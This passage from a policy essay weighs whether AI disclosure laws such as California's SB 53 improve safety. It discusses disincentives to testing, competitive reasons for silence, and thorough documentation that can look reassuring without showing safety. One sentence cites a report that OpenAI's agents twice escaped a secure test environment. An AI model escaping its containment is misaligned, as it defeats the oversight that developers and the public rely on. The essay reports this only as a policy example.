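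The table resembles Bui's account of toxic chemicals, in which governments used the information more than markets did. New legislation is also one result SB 53's supporters wanted, since Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy.

The disclosures about Hugging Face and the visa applications were voluntary, so they are poor evidence about what required disclosure achieves. SB 53 did apply to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, but the model's card led to a public argument and no known change in safeguards. Improvements after an accident also don't always result from disclosure. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) cites a September *Fortune* headline reporting that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. OpenAI would have had good reason to pause even if it had told no one about the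 escape.

Required disclosure may also have effects that don't appear in this record. A developer that knows it must publish a test result may fix the problem first, as some chemical companies promised to do before their first reports, and outsiders would see only the better result. SB 53 has also been in force for less than a year, and there is no good record of developers' earlier internal conduct to compare against.

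### Could disclosure lead companies to test less?

Requiring companies to publish bad results can make a useful test unprofitable. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw. Finding the flaw early would save the company $20 million, so the test is worth $4 million on average and the company runs it. If the company must publish any flaw it finds, and publishing costs it $18 million in lost sales and lawsuits, finding the flaw leaves it only $2 million better off. The test is then worth $400,000 on average, less than it costs, so the company skips it.

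The heart surgery study is the closest evidence that disclosure can have this kind of effect, because surgeons avoided the patients most likely to worsen their published results. A developer could similarly avoid the tests its model is most likely to fail. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites evidence from cyber insurance that companies hide investigators' findings to avoid creating proof of negligence. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that, without legal protection, developers and others would have strong reasons to suppress information about risks.

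*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which competition gives laboratories another reason to stay silent. A laboratory that warns the public about a dangerous ability also reveals its progress, which may prompt a rival to invest sooner. In the model, more advanced laboratories lose more from this and so withhold warnings more often. But if a laboratory's only benefit from warning is a lower risk of a shared accident, the warnings it gives still reduce that risk overall. The model covers voluntary warnings and has not been tested against laboratories' real decisions.

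None of this shows that an AI developer has cut its testing because of a disclosure law, though outsiders would struggle to detect such a cut. Even without a disclosure law, companies have reasons to avoid written evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, and argues that documentation requirements with outside scrutiny would counter this. Such requirements work best if they require companies to test as well as report, as California's AB 1 would do for risk assessments.

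### Can a thorough document pass for safety?

A long system card can look reassuring without showing that a model is safe. *AI Transparency Atlas* put xAI among the frontier developers whose documentation met about 80% of its criteria. In the same month, the Foundation Model Transparency Index gave xAI 14 out of 100. Both scores may be fair because the two projects looked for different things, but a customer who saw only the first would get a much better impression of the company than one who saw only the second. Across all the models it scored, the *Atlas* found the largest gaps in information about deception, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and child safety.

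Stanford Law School's gap analysis rates SB 53 as strong on the volume of disclosure but criticizes it for not checking whether readers understand what they receive. This is a weakness, though volume and comprehension are both imperfect measures of whether a document prevents harm. The evidence that AI documents are incomplete or hard to compare is stronger than the evidence that one led a particular reader to take a risk.

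Disclosure could also falsely reassure legislators. A third essay in The Regulatory Review calls it a "fig leaf" that lets governments avoid real regulation. The first AI disclosure laws have not ended demands for stronger ones. Illinois added mandatory audits less than a year after SB 53 became law, and AB 1 would let California suspend a dangerous model. The risk of false reassurance is greater in Congress, where the FRONTIER Act would block stronger state rules.
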